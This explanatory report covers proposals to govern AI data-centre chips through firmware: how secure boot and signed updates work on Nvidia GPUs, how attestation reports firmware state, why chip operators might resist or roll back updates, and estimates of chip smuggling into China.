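# Governing AI chips through firmware: attestation, usage records, offline licences and rollback

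## What is chip firmware, and why govern AI chips through it?

Firmware is low-level code, stored with a chip, that starts the chip and controls its basic functions. Most AI chips in data centres load only firmware signed by their maker, so the maker keeps some control over a chip after selling it. Since 2024, AI policy researchers have proposed using that control to govern the chips. A firmware update could make a chip report what software it runs, record how much work it does, or stop working without a valid licence. The aim is to enforce export controls on chips that are already in other people's possession. Some proposals would also enforce safety rules or international agreements on AI.

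### The chip and its firmware

An AI chip is a processor built to do many multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and other firms first designed to draw 3D scenes in video games. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, and people in this field often compare other chips to it.

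*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of the most advanced models use such chips in bulk, in some cases more than 100,000 H100s for one system. Yet high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Nvidia dominates their design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their fabrication. A rule about these chips therefore needs only a few firms to cooperate and leaves nearly all other electronics unaffected.

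Several layers of code lie between a user's program and the chip. Suppose an engineer runs a program that multiplies two large tables of numbers. The program passes the job to the driver, software on the host computer that translates requests into commands for that kind of chip and sends them to it. Firmware is the layer below the driver. It sets the voltages and clock speeds and initializes the memory before the first command arrives, then manages heat and power while the chip works.

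The operator, meaning whoever runs the chip, can delete, alter or replace a driver, so a restriction placed there lasts only as long as the operator allows it. Firmware is harder to change because the chip checks the maker's signature, in a chain of steps at start-up, before it runs the code. The silicon is harder still, since nobody can change its circuits after it leaves the factory. The maker can revise firmware for years after the sale, but the operator cannot if the signature checks hold.

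Besides the maker and the operator, governance involves a verifier, who checks claims about a chip, and a regulator, who decides whether the operator may use it.

### Hashes, keys, signatures, nonces and fuses

Nearly every proposal relies on the same few tools. One is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a firmware file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one character of the file produces an unrelated result. With a good hash function, constructing a second file with the same hash is infeasible, so a device can compare hashes instead of whole files.

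A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers: a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. A chip maker, for instance, can keep one private key at headquarters and build the matching public key into every chip it sells.

A digital signature combines a hash function with a pair of keys, one private and one public. To sign a firmware file *m*, the maker computes σ = Sign(private key, H(*m*)), where H is the hash function, and ships σ with the file. The chip computes H(*m*) itself and runs Verify(public key, H(*m*), σ), which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed that exact file. If an operator edits one line of the firmware, the hash changes and the check fails. A signature proves who issued a file but not that the file is current, so firmware signed three years ago still passes.

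To check that a reply is new, the verifier also uses a nonce, a number used only once. It might send the chip the number 7301 (real nonces are far longer) and require the chip to include it in the signed reply. A recording of an earlier reply would contain a different number, so the verifier would reject it.

A fuse is a one-time programmable bit in the chip. An electrical pulse "blows" the fuse by permanently changing it from 0 to 1. If each fuse stands for one firmware version and the maker's update has blown two of them, the chip can reject any firmware older than version 2, and nobody can lower the count.

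### What happens after the sale

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later and has revised them several times since, sometimes loosening them for particular chips. Nvidia's leading Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits to China in November 2026, according to an AFP report relayed in Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

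These controls act at the moment of export. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that neither exporters nor US officials have a reliable way to learn who holds a chip afterwards. Enforcement relies on exporters checking their buyers against a government blacklist. A smuggler can set up a new shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, but investigators may need years to expose it. In one case CNAS describes, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

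Later cases are bigger. US prosecutors have charged employees of the server company Super Micro with illegally routing $510 million worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that the smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Having chips identify themselves is appealing partly because a private key inside the chip can't be removed that way.

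Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the number in two ways, counting in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The first method added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch then adjusted that figure down for allegations that may be false or overstated and up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers inside China by the likely volume per seller, for a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the uncertainty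 comes from the share of smuggling that is ever detected, which Epoch guessed was about a quarter but could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

Nvidia disputes that the problem is serious. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a company spokesperson puts diversion at less than half of one percent "in recent court cases" and calls it "a drop in the bucket". But court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors found. A small share of Nvidia's worldwide output can also be a large share of one country's chips.

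Other evidence suggests larger numbers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2026 that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts that to 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, depending on the chip model, but this conversion is a guess, and SemiAnalysis did not publish a chip count.

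A chip can also stay where its export licence allows while a customer in another country rents it over the internet. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres renting more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. To apply the rule, officials need to know who is renting the chips, and they rely largely on data centres to answer questions about their customers.

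Compliance with safety rules is also hard to check. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU, US and UK approaches and found that all of them rely on computing figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical means of checking those figures.

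### Where the idea came from

When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the chip controls in October 2023, it invited proposals for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large models "with capabilities of concern". It suggested that it could exempt chips with such features from the controls.

Two studies followed in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) set out a plan in stages:

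1. In the short term, makers would send firmware updates to exported chips. These would carry an early version of an operating licence, a renewable permission without which the chip stops, tied to the terms of the export licence.
2. Next, makers would make the hardware tamper-evident, so that interference leaves lasting traces. That could be enough wherever inspectors can visit from time to time.
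3. Later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing, so that interference fails or disables the device and inspections matter less.

CNAS thought this realistic because chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, which commercial users rely on for other purposes. Google, for example, uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that chips in its data centres have not been compromised. But the makers had not designed those features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop adequate hardware security. It described the first stage, a firmware licence, only as an extra precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion.

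Ten days after the CNAS publication, the research organisation RAND published a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. Its subtitle refers to the search for technical grounds to exempt advanced chips from export controls. According to the abstract preserved in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper discusses two mechanisms that could limit how US-designed chips are used, how an adversary might attack them, and how they might be protected.

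The CNAS and RAND studies were broad surveys. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, April 2024) gave the first detailed design for firmware alone. Petrie took the operating licence from those studies and looked for the simplest version that an update could deliver, in which a chip halts once it has used up a signed allowance of work. Petrie roughly guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, with deployment possible within a year on both new chips and chips already sold. Better-protected hardware would follow in two to four years and accept the same licences, so a regulator could set up the approval process once and keep it.

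By 2025 the idea had spread from export-control specialists to writers on AI and national security, and the list of proposed functions had grown. Firmware might disable a chip that had been taken into a prohibited country, let it connect only to approved chips, or allow it to run trained models but not train new ones.

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) turns to hardware. It still treats firmware as the fastest route, but warns that a sophisticated physical attack could target a single point of failure. It proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across future chips, each checking for authorisation separately. By Ansari's figures, 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

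### Why not wait for better hardware?

The main argument for firmware is that hardened chips would take years to develop and deploy. Ansari notes that the CNAS work allows 4 years for sufficiently wide deployment, on top of the 18 months to 4 years of development. Had chip firms started in January 2024, hardened chips would have become widespread between mid-2029 and early 2032. In April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip metering of computation, one of the central functions, as needing research and development.

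Every chip sold before the new hardware is available adds to the stock of chips that lack it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that these chips will stay in service for years but does not consider this a fatal flaw. It compares the situation to the phase-outs of leaded petrol and ozone-depleting gases, in which governments set stricter standards for new production and tolerated a long transition.

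The industry's growth lends that reply some support. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that pace held and nobody retired a chip, the chips sold before a given date would make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power one year later and 16% after two years.

Older chips would keep working, though. A cluster that can train a dangerous model today can train the same model in three years, and probably a better one as methods improve. Old chips are also still in demand. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 had tripled in price. For chips like these, a firmware update is the only proposed on-chip control that does not require new hardware.

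A firmware update could make a chip report its identity and the code it has loaded, record how much it computes, or restrict what it does when a licence runs out. Each function depends on the operator installing the update and then being unable to remove it. Epoch AI believes smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, and the owners of those chips have strong reasons to refuse the update. An operator who does install it may later try to restore the previous firmware, which lacks the new functions and still carries the maker's valid signature.

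## Why can only the maker change the firmware, and how would an update reach chips already sold?

An AI chip runs a chain of signature checks at start-up, called secure boot. Nvidia holds the private keys for its own chips, so nobody else can produce firmware that passes. An update reaches chips already sold only when someone installs it, normally the operator.

### Secure boot on an Nvidia chip

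Besides the thousands of units that do the arithmetic, a GPU contains several small processors that run firmware, such as one that manages power and another that handles security. On recent chips, a "GPU System Processor" runs the main firmware, which controls the chip while it works. *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes different privilege levels for this code. The most privileged code can reach almost everything on the chip, and the hardware itself verifies that code's signature. That code then verifies and starts the less privileged code.

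A chain of checks like this needs a starting point that nobody can alter. Engineers call it the root of trust: the fixed code and keys in the silicon on which all later checks depend. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* gives the start-up sequence for Hopper, the H100's generation, and its successor Blackwell:

1. When the power comes on, a dedicated security processor starts running code from read-only memory inside the GPU. It runs independently of the host computer.
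2. The driver on the host waits until the security processor is ready. It then sends the location of the next stage of firmware in the host's memory, along with a hash, a signature and a public key.
3. The security processor checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts that stage. If the check fails, the stage does not start.
4. The stage that has just started checks the main firmware and launches it.

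The chip must also check that the public key in step 2 is the maker's. Otherwise, an operator could alter the firmware, sign it with its own private key and send the matching public key, and the signature would be mathematically valid. A common solution is to store a hash of the maker's public key in the silicon and reject any key whose hash doesn't match. In the Nvidia white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) trace trust in the firmware back to the root of trust on the chip and a key fused into the GPU. They add that once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset.

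Some cards also carry a separate security chip, the CEC. Nvidia (2024) describes it in the product brief for the H100 NVL, a version of the H100 on a plug-in card. The CEC checks the firmware stored on the card before it lets the GPU start from it, and the brief lists three functions:

- **Code authentication** is the signature check.
- **Rollback protection** makes the card refuse firmware older than a stored minimum version.
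- **Key revocation** lets Nvidia retire a signing key, for instance after a theft, so that cards stop accepting it.

Petrie inferred from this passage that the H100 could support a licence delivered by firmware alone. A card needs memory that the operator cannot rewrite, both to enforce a minimum version and to support a licence system.

When the CEC was in short supply, Nvidia offered versions of six cards from the earlier Ampere generation without it, including one model of the A100. Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIE Products Without CEC* says these cards keep secure boot and rollback protection, which the GPU's own root of trust provides. They lose key revocation and firmware attestation, the signed report that shows a remote party which firmware is running. An operator could install a governance update on such a card but would have difficulty proving that it was installed.

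The firmware is stored in two places. Some of it is in memory on the card (8 megabits on the H100 NVL), which engineers call a ROM even though an update can rewrite it. The rest, including the main firmware, is in files on the host computer that the driver supplies at each start. An update might mean rewriting the card's memory, replacing files on a disk that the operator controls, or both. The operator can keep copies of the old files, so the update lasts only if the chip refuses to load them.

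### How Nvidia came to require signatures

Nvidia began to require signed firmware in 2014. That September, Nvidia engineer Andy Ritger told the developers of Nouveau, an independent open-source driver for Nvidia GPUs, that some functions of the new Maxwell chips would work only with firmware that Nvidia had signed (Ritger, 2014, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*). The list of restricted functions was short, but Ritger expected it to grow and suspected that this would "not be the most popular decision".

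The developers could no longer write their own firmware for those functions. Their 2016 *Status Report* lists what they were missing on the second version of Maxwell. The driver needed one set of signed files to accelerate graphics or video, and another to manage the fans or change clock speeds efficiently. Nvidia released the graphics files in February 2016, well over a year after Ritger's message. Airlie, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, notes in the talk *nouveau* that the developers had no firmware for changing the clock speeds.

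The developers of Nouveau, an open driver for Nvidia chips, eventually got power management by loading Nvidia's own firmware. That firmware runs on the GPU System Processor, which Nvidia introduced with its Turing chips in 2018. The Nouveau project reports that its driver can use the firmware for power management on Turing and later chips from Linux 6.7 onward. By then Nvidia's signature covered far more than it had in 2014. Collabora's *Introducing NVK*, published by a consultancy that works on the open drivers, describes the hardware as dependent on signed firmware for display, running jobs and power management.

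This history is decent evidence that the signing requirement holds against skilled programmers with ordinary equipment. They had good reasons to want their own firmware and years to produce it. But they also wanted a driver that anyone could lawfully install, so a stolen key or an attack that required opening each card would have been no use to them, though either might help a smuggler.

Data-centre chips followed the same course. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, Nvidia dates its firmware authentication to the V100, the chip before the A100. The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's operation to make it skip a check. Hopper added a start-up process that measures the code it loads, so that the chip can later report what was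 loaded.

### The maker can sign an update but cannot push it

If an operator deletes a licence check from the firmware, the chip will not load the altered file. To remove the restriction, the operator would need a validly signed file without it, a flaw in the checking code, or a way to tamper with the hardware. Tampering is a real possibility, since Nertney and Mandakolathur place "sophisticated physical attacks" outside the threats that their chips' confidential-computing features address.

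A regulator can't write the firmware either. If the US government wanted every H100 to carry a licence check, it would have to persuade or compel Nvidia to write one and sign it.

Nvidia cannot normally install that firmware in someone else's data centre. It publishes an update, and the operator decides when to apply it. Nvidia's release notes for the GB300, a Blackwell system, direct customers to an update guide. The H100 brief also mentions "out-of-band" updates, but in a data centre the operator usually controls these too, because they go through the server's management controller, a small separate computer that the operator's technicians use for maintenance. Nvidia also lets operators block updates from the host, which is useful to a cloud company that doesn't want its tenants changing the firmware.

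Phones commonly download updates from their maker, but a cluster of AI chips may have no internet connection, possibly because its operator keeps it offline for security.

### Ways to get an update installed

Petrie's plan is easy to apply to new chips, because the factory would load the licensing firmware and raise the minimum version before shipping them. For chips already sold, Petrie suggested that governments compel owners to install the update if the law allowed it. If not, the US Commerce Department could make the update a condition of keeping a "presumption of approval" for future chip purchases, meaning that officials grant an export licence unless they find a reason to refuse. The maker could also require the update for warranty coverage and technical support.

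Nvidia could also deliver governance functions alongside new drivers. Ritger told the Nouveau developers that Nvidia's engineers change the firmware and driver together and do not guarantee that new versions work with old ones. An operator who wants the latest driver may therefore have to accept the latest firmware, including any governance functions in it.

Operators already update firmware for ordinary reasons. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* advises users of one security mode on eight-GPU Hopper servers to install firmware 1.7.0, because a fault in version 1.6.0 could make a GPU disappear from the system during start-up. Nvidia also does not support going back to version 1.7.1 or earlier for customers who use its Secure AI features with version 1.8.0 or later. Customers who want those features and Nvidia's support therefore already accept some limits on which firmware they run.

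The weakness of this approach is that an old driver still works with its old firmware. An operator who freezes both gives up fixes and new features, but the chips calculate as fast as before. The operator might also write a driver that pairs newer software with older firmware, though doing this for AI work would be a big job. Collabora's *Mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for Nouveau users* reports that most developers of NVK, an open graphics driver for Nvidia chips, have no access to Hopper hardware and have not been able to test their support for it.

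How well each measure works depends on what the operator stands to lose:

| Measure | Cooperative cloud company | Reluctant cloud company | Smuggler with an isolated cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Effective, and binds its competitors too | Effective if the regulator can check and punish | Little effect: the operator is already breaking the law |
| Condition on future purchases | Effective but hardly needed | Strong while the company needs new chips | Little effect: the operator buys through intermediaries |
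| Warranty and support | Helpful | Moderate, and weaker as chips age | Little effect: the operator probably has neither |
| New drivers that need new firmware | Effective through routine updates | Slow: the company can postpone them | Weak: the operator can keep the old versions |

Even a cooperative company would have to stop the work on each server, because new firmware takes effect only after a reset. A cluster of 100,000 H100s with eight to a server has 12,500 servers, and at 500 servers a day the update would take 25 days. The company would also worry about bugs, since a faulty licence check could halt a paying customer's training run. Petrie wanted auditors and security researchers with no ties to the chip makers to test the design before its release. A maker might otherwise give priority to low cost and few disruptions for its customers. Petrie also suggested rewarding researchers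 who find flaws and report them privately, with the makers funding the rewards if the law allowed.

A reluctant company might update only the servers it expects inspectors to see. The regulator would therefore need proof from each chip, and a record of how many chips the company owns. If the company bought 10,000 chips and sent proof for 9,400, it would have to account for the other 600. Petrie's plan relies on attestation for this proof, which would ideally also show that the chip's minimum firmware version has gone up. Without that evidence, the company could install the update, send its proof and then restore the old firmware. Ampere cards without a CEC could not supply firmware attestation, so the regulator would have to inspect them, accept the owner's word or require the owner to retire them.

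The condition on future purchases is probably the strongest measure against such a company, because a large cloud provider needs a steady supply of new chips and officials can refuse a licence without first proving an offence in court. Losing the warranty matters less as a chip ages, and the owner of a five-year-old A100 may no longer have one.

None of this gives a smuggler much reason to update chips that are already in an isolated cluster, so the update has to be installed before the chips are smuggled. If the 2,400 chips in CNAS's Malaysian case had left the factory with licensing firmware, the restriction would still have applied in China, and the regulator could have stopped issuing licences once it learned of the move. Smugglers would then presumably pay more for chips that had never received the update.

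A firmware mandate would therefore do little about the chips that smugglers have already brought into China. It could do more about chips in foreign data centres that rent to Chinese customers, because many of their operators bought the chips legally and want to buy more.

### How long would the firmware take to develop?

Petrie's 2024 estimates were three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. They were rough because the difficulty depends on details of the chips that their makers do not publish. One reason for optimism was that Nvidia had already shipped something probably harder in 2021, when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards. That restriction had to distinguish mining from other work, while a basic licence check simply stops all work. But negotiations with Nvidia, new legislation or resistance from operators could easily take longer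 than the programming.

As of April 2026, no public prototype on an AI chip appears to have followed the original proposal. A year after that proposal, Petrie and Aarne (2025) wrote in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that licensing firmware for existing chips "may be possible". In April 2026, Ansari rated chips that slow down or stop when a licence lapses as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari rated each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented version.

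The lack of a prototype is weaker evidence against the idea than it might seem. An outside researcher can write licensing firmware but can't load it on an H100, because only Nvidia can sign it. A university team could demonstrate the logic in a simulation or on a programmable chip, but that wouldn't show whether an H100 has enough protected memory for the licence records or whether the halting mechanism would work reliably on the real hardware. Nvidia could answer those questions, but it has had no strong reason to try. As an incentive, Petrie suggested letting it sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

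Firmware would still come sooner than protections built into new chips, even if the estimates are far too optimistic. Petrie and Aarne calculate that chips with built-in protections would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones in frontier AI development, counting from the day a maker starts work on the protections. If the licensing firmware took two years to develop instead of six months, it would still be ready before the shortest of those periods ended.

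## How can a chip prove what software it is running?

Through attestation, a chip can send an outsider signed hashes of the firmware it has loaded. Secure boot checks firmware inside the chip, where a regulator can't observe the result. With attestation, the regulator can learn which firmware passed those checks without sending an inspector.

### From a key in the silicon to a signed report

Nvidia publishes only part of its design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest for the H100 by intercepting traffic between the chip and its software and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. An attestation works like this:

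1. At the factory, Nvidia fuses a unique private key into the chip. It also signs a certificate, a statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
2. Each time the chip starts, it hashes its firmware stage by stage. Each hash is a measurement.
3. The chip combines its fused secret with some of the measurements to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. It certifies this pair with the factory key.
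4. A verifier sends the chip a nonce.
5. The chip builds a report R = (nonce, m₁, m₂, …, m₆₄), where each m is a measurement of a piece of firmware or a setting. It returns R with the signature σ = Sign(attestation private key, H(R)).
6. The verifier checks σ and the certificates, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them.
7. The verifier compares each measurement with its reference value, the hash that a known good copy produces.

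Five certificates form a chain from the attestation key up to a root certificate that Nvidia signs itself. The operator's driver supplies some of them, and an operator could alter the driver to supply false ones, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate.

Nvidia can revoke a chip's certificate if, for example, someone extracts the chip's private key, which would let them sign false reports on an ordinary computer. The query about revocation carries its own nonce, so an operator can't record Nvidia's answer from before the key was stolen and replay it.

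### One changed file

Suppose a maker releases firmware version 3, which adds a licence check. It consists of three files, and the maker publishes a reference value for each, shortened here to four characters. An operator installs version 3 and proves it to the regulator. Later the operator puts back the version 2 copy of one file, the main firmware. The maker signed that copy too, so the chip loads it unless a minimum-version rule prevents this. The verifier then sends the nonce 4826 and gets this reply:

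| Item | Expected | In the chip's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 4826 | 4826 | Match |
| Start-up code | a41c | a41c | Match |
| Main firmware | 77e0 | c2d8 | **Mismatch** |
| Power-management firmware | 0b95 | 0b95 | Match |

The verifier rejects the report because one hash is wrong, even though the signature is valid and the chip is genuine. The operator can't change the reported hash, c2d8, to the expected 77e0 without invalidating the signature. The operator also can't reuse last month's passing report, because it contains a different nonce.

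If the operator put back all three files, the outcome would depend on which reference values the verifier used. Nvidia's verifier reads the version numbers in the report and fetches the reference values for those versions. Every hash would then match, and the verifier would correctly identify the firmware as genuine version 2. To catch this, the regulator needs its own rule rejecting anything below version 3. The rule is easy to apply because Nvidia's results include the version numbers, but a regulator that checked only for a "pass" would miss the change.

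### Nvidia's attestation service

Nvidia runs one online service that publishes reference values and another that answers queries about revoked certificates. A third, Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, does the whole comparison and returns a signed result. Customers can also run Nvidia's verification software themselves.

According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, an attestation result includes the overall pass or fail, whether the nonce matched, the status of each certificate, the chip's model and unique identifier, and its driver and firmware versions. It also records whether secure boot is on and whether the chip's debugging facilities are enabled. Engineers use these facilities to look inside a running chip, so a verifier would normally want them off. One older format also lists the measurements that failed to match, with their expected and measured values, which would help a regulator tell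 a botched update from a deliberate change.

Nvidia generates the reference values when it builds each driver and firmware version, then signs and publishes them in a separate file for each version, called a manifest. The values cover the firmware stored on the card, the firmware that the driver loads, the hardware configuration, and various settings at start-up and during operation. The public list reproduced by the IETF, an internet standards body, also includes manifests for Nvidia's network adapters and switches.

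Outsiders have no obvious way to recompute these values, because most of the firmware is closed. A match shows that the chip loaded the build whose hash Nvidia published, but not what that build does. If Nvidia shipped a licence check with a bug or a secret exception, every chip would still pass attestation. The regulator would also need to audit the firmware and link the audited code to the published hash.

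The regulator would gain only limited independence by running its own verifier, because Nvidia would still certify the keys, write the firmware, publish the reference values and answer the revocation queries. This is probably acceptable to a US agency that can question Nvidia's staff. A Chinese or European regulator, or the parties to an international agreement, might find it harder to accept.

An update changes the measurements, so the old reference values no longer match. Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells customers to check that Nvidia supports the new combination of software and to update their reference values before they release any keys. These keys usually decrypt an AI model. A company that runs its model on someone else's servers can send the model encrypted and release the key only after the servers pass attestation. If the company doesn't update the reference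 values, a legitimate server fails the check and can't get the key.

A regulator would face the same problem on a larger scale. During a rollout that takes weeks, it would have to accept both the old and new versions, and an operator could claim that any server still running the old one was waiting to be updated. A firm cut-off date would remove that excuse, but operators with genuine delays would also miss it. Such delays are likely to be common. VentureBeat reports a survey by the research firm IDC and an industry consortium in which 84% of respondents described difficulties with validating attestations.

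### A genuine chip, known firmware and a known workload

In GPU attestation, certificates can support the claim that the chip is genuine, and measurements can support the claim that it loaded particular firmware. Nvidia likewise describes its service as proof of genuine hardware running authentic Nvidia firmware. Attestation doesn't show which program the chip is running, though people often assume it does. A GPU's measurements can stay the same all day even if it forecasts the weather in the morning and trains a chatbot in the afternoon.

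Nvidia's GPU attestation does not even check the driver that runs on the host computer. In the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes modifying part of the driver and being surprised that attestation still passed. According to the reply, the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU.

Checking the host requires a second attestation, from the server's main processor (CPU). Recent Intel and AMD server CPUs support confidential computing, which isolates and encrypts a workload so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The CPU runs the workload in a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, and measures the system loaded into it at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party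 checks the CPU's signed report together with the GPU's. If the developer's altered driver were part of the measured system, it would probably fail this check because it would change the system's hash.

A host whose software was measured at launch can still run many different workloads. Suppose the approved system contains a standard library for AI work. An engineer could use it to run a small test or to train a model large enough to need reporting under the EU's AI Act, and the launch measurement would be the same in both cases. To tell which happened, a verifier needs either a system that will run only approved programs or a trusted record of the code that the host submitted to the GPU.

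Commercial software already does some of this for approved programs. Many data centres use Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across servers. Nvidia's version of the same guidance for Kubernetes treats the hash of the program's packaged files as a separate item, alongside the firmware and the measured system. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, combines the GPU's evidence and the CPU's measurement in one report and enforces a policy on each server. This could show that a server started the approved training program. But a training program usually reads its data and settings from other files, so its hash alone may not distinguish a one-hour test from a three-month run. Proposed workload certificates, which are signed records of what a chip computed, are meant to make that distinction possible.

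Nvidia designed these features for a customer who rents a server and distrusts the company that owns it. That customer controls the software in the virtual machine and wants the checks to work. A regulator may instead have to distrust whoever controls that software. On Nvidia's chips, the driver sets a "ready-state" that tracks whether attestation has passed, and in confidential mode, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, programs can run on the GPU only after it has. An operator who controls the driver might set this state without a real check. A regulator would therefore need to receive the attestation reports itself and be able to penalise failed ones, for example by refusing the next licence.

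The same issue arises with a newer Nvidia product, Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run their models on whole servers in other companies' data centres. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the developer operates and verifies the system itself, and that the data centre's owner stays outside the trusted boundary. This protects the model from theft. But if a safety rule applies to the developer, the developer's own verification gives the regulator no proof, and the data centre's owner may be unable to see enough to help.

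### How many chips can attest together?

Several policy papers state that confidential computing does not work across multiple GPUs. This was once close to the truth. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could test only one at a time, because their system did not support using them together. Nvidia's later documentation describes much larger groups:

| Generation | Largest documented group | Links between the GPUs |
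|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Inside the protected domain |

Nvidia announced general availability of the eight-GPU Hopper mode in April 2025, with attestation of both the GPUs and the switches that connect them. Multi-GPU support for Blackwell took longer. The August 2025 release notes listed support for only a single B200, but in March 2026 the cloud company Corvex (2026) announced that it was using encrypted links between B200s in production. The Rubin system extends the protection from one server to a whole rack.

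These modes work only if the server's CPU also supports confidential computing. Nvidia's Kubernetes design, covered in *Supported Platforms*, also requires an operator to put every GPU on a server into confidential mode and assign them all to one virtual machine. A cloud company that rents out a server's GPUs individually could not use that design.

Confidential mode also reduces speed somewhat. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (July 2026) advertises up to 98% of normal performance. In Nvidia's own test of a large language model on B300s, confidential mode reduced the amount of text generated per second by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. The test covered only running a trained model. Training involves much more traffic between GPUs, so the slowdown could be different.

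Even a 72-GPU group is small compared with the clusters that train the most advanced models. A cluster of 100,000 Rubin GPUs would contain about 1,390 such groups. Each group's report is small, so a verifier can collect them all automatically. It is harder to tell whether the groups are training a single huge model or thousands of small ones, because passing reports show only the condition of each group.

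Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for several of its network adapters and for the switches in its newest systems. A verifier could use this attestation to check that the equipment runs approved firmware, but would also need a trusted log of the traffic to show which groups exchanged data.

### What a report reveals about the operator

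An attestation report contains an identifier unique to the chip. If a company has updated only some of its chips and submits their reports twice to cover the rest, a regulator can see that the identifiers repeat. The report does not contain the model, its training data or its users' prompts.

Collected over time, the same identifiers show roughly how many chips a business uses, when it buys more and which ones it retires. The version numbers show how quickly it installs security updates, which would be useful to an attacker. Results can also include identifiers for the connections between GPUs and switches, which partly reveal how the business has wired its servers.

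Nvidia may learn more from attestation than the regulator does. According to its privacy notice, it collects IP addresses and each chip's unique identity when customers use the attestation service, and deletes the data when it no longer needs them for running the service, security or troubleshooting. An IP address often gives a rough location. An operator in a country on poor terms with the United States might well object to giving a US company a running list of its chips.

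Running the verification software locally reduces this exposure but doesn't remove it, because the software still contacts Nvidia to check whether certificates have been revoked. The regulator could run the software itself. Nvidia would then see the regulator's IP address instead of the operator's, but it would still see the chips' certificates.

### Why a report covers only one moment

Nvidia describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". This suits a customer who wants to check a server before sending it a secret. A regulator wants to know what the chip runs over the following months, but the nonce proves only that the chip made its report after the verifier asked for it.

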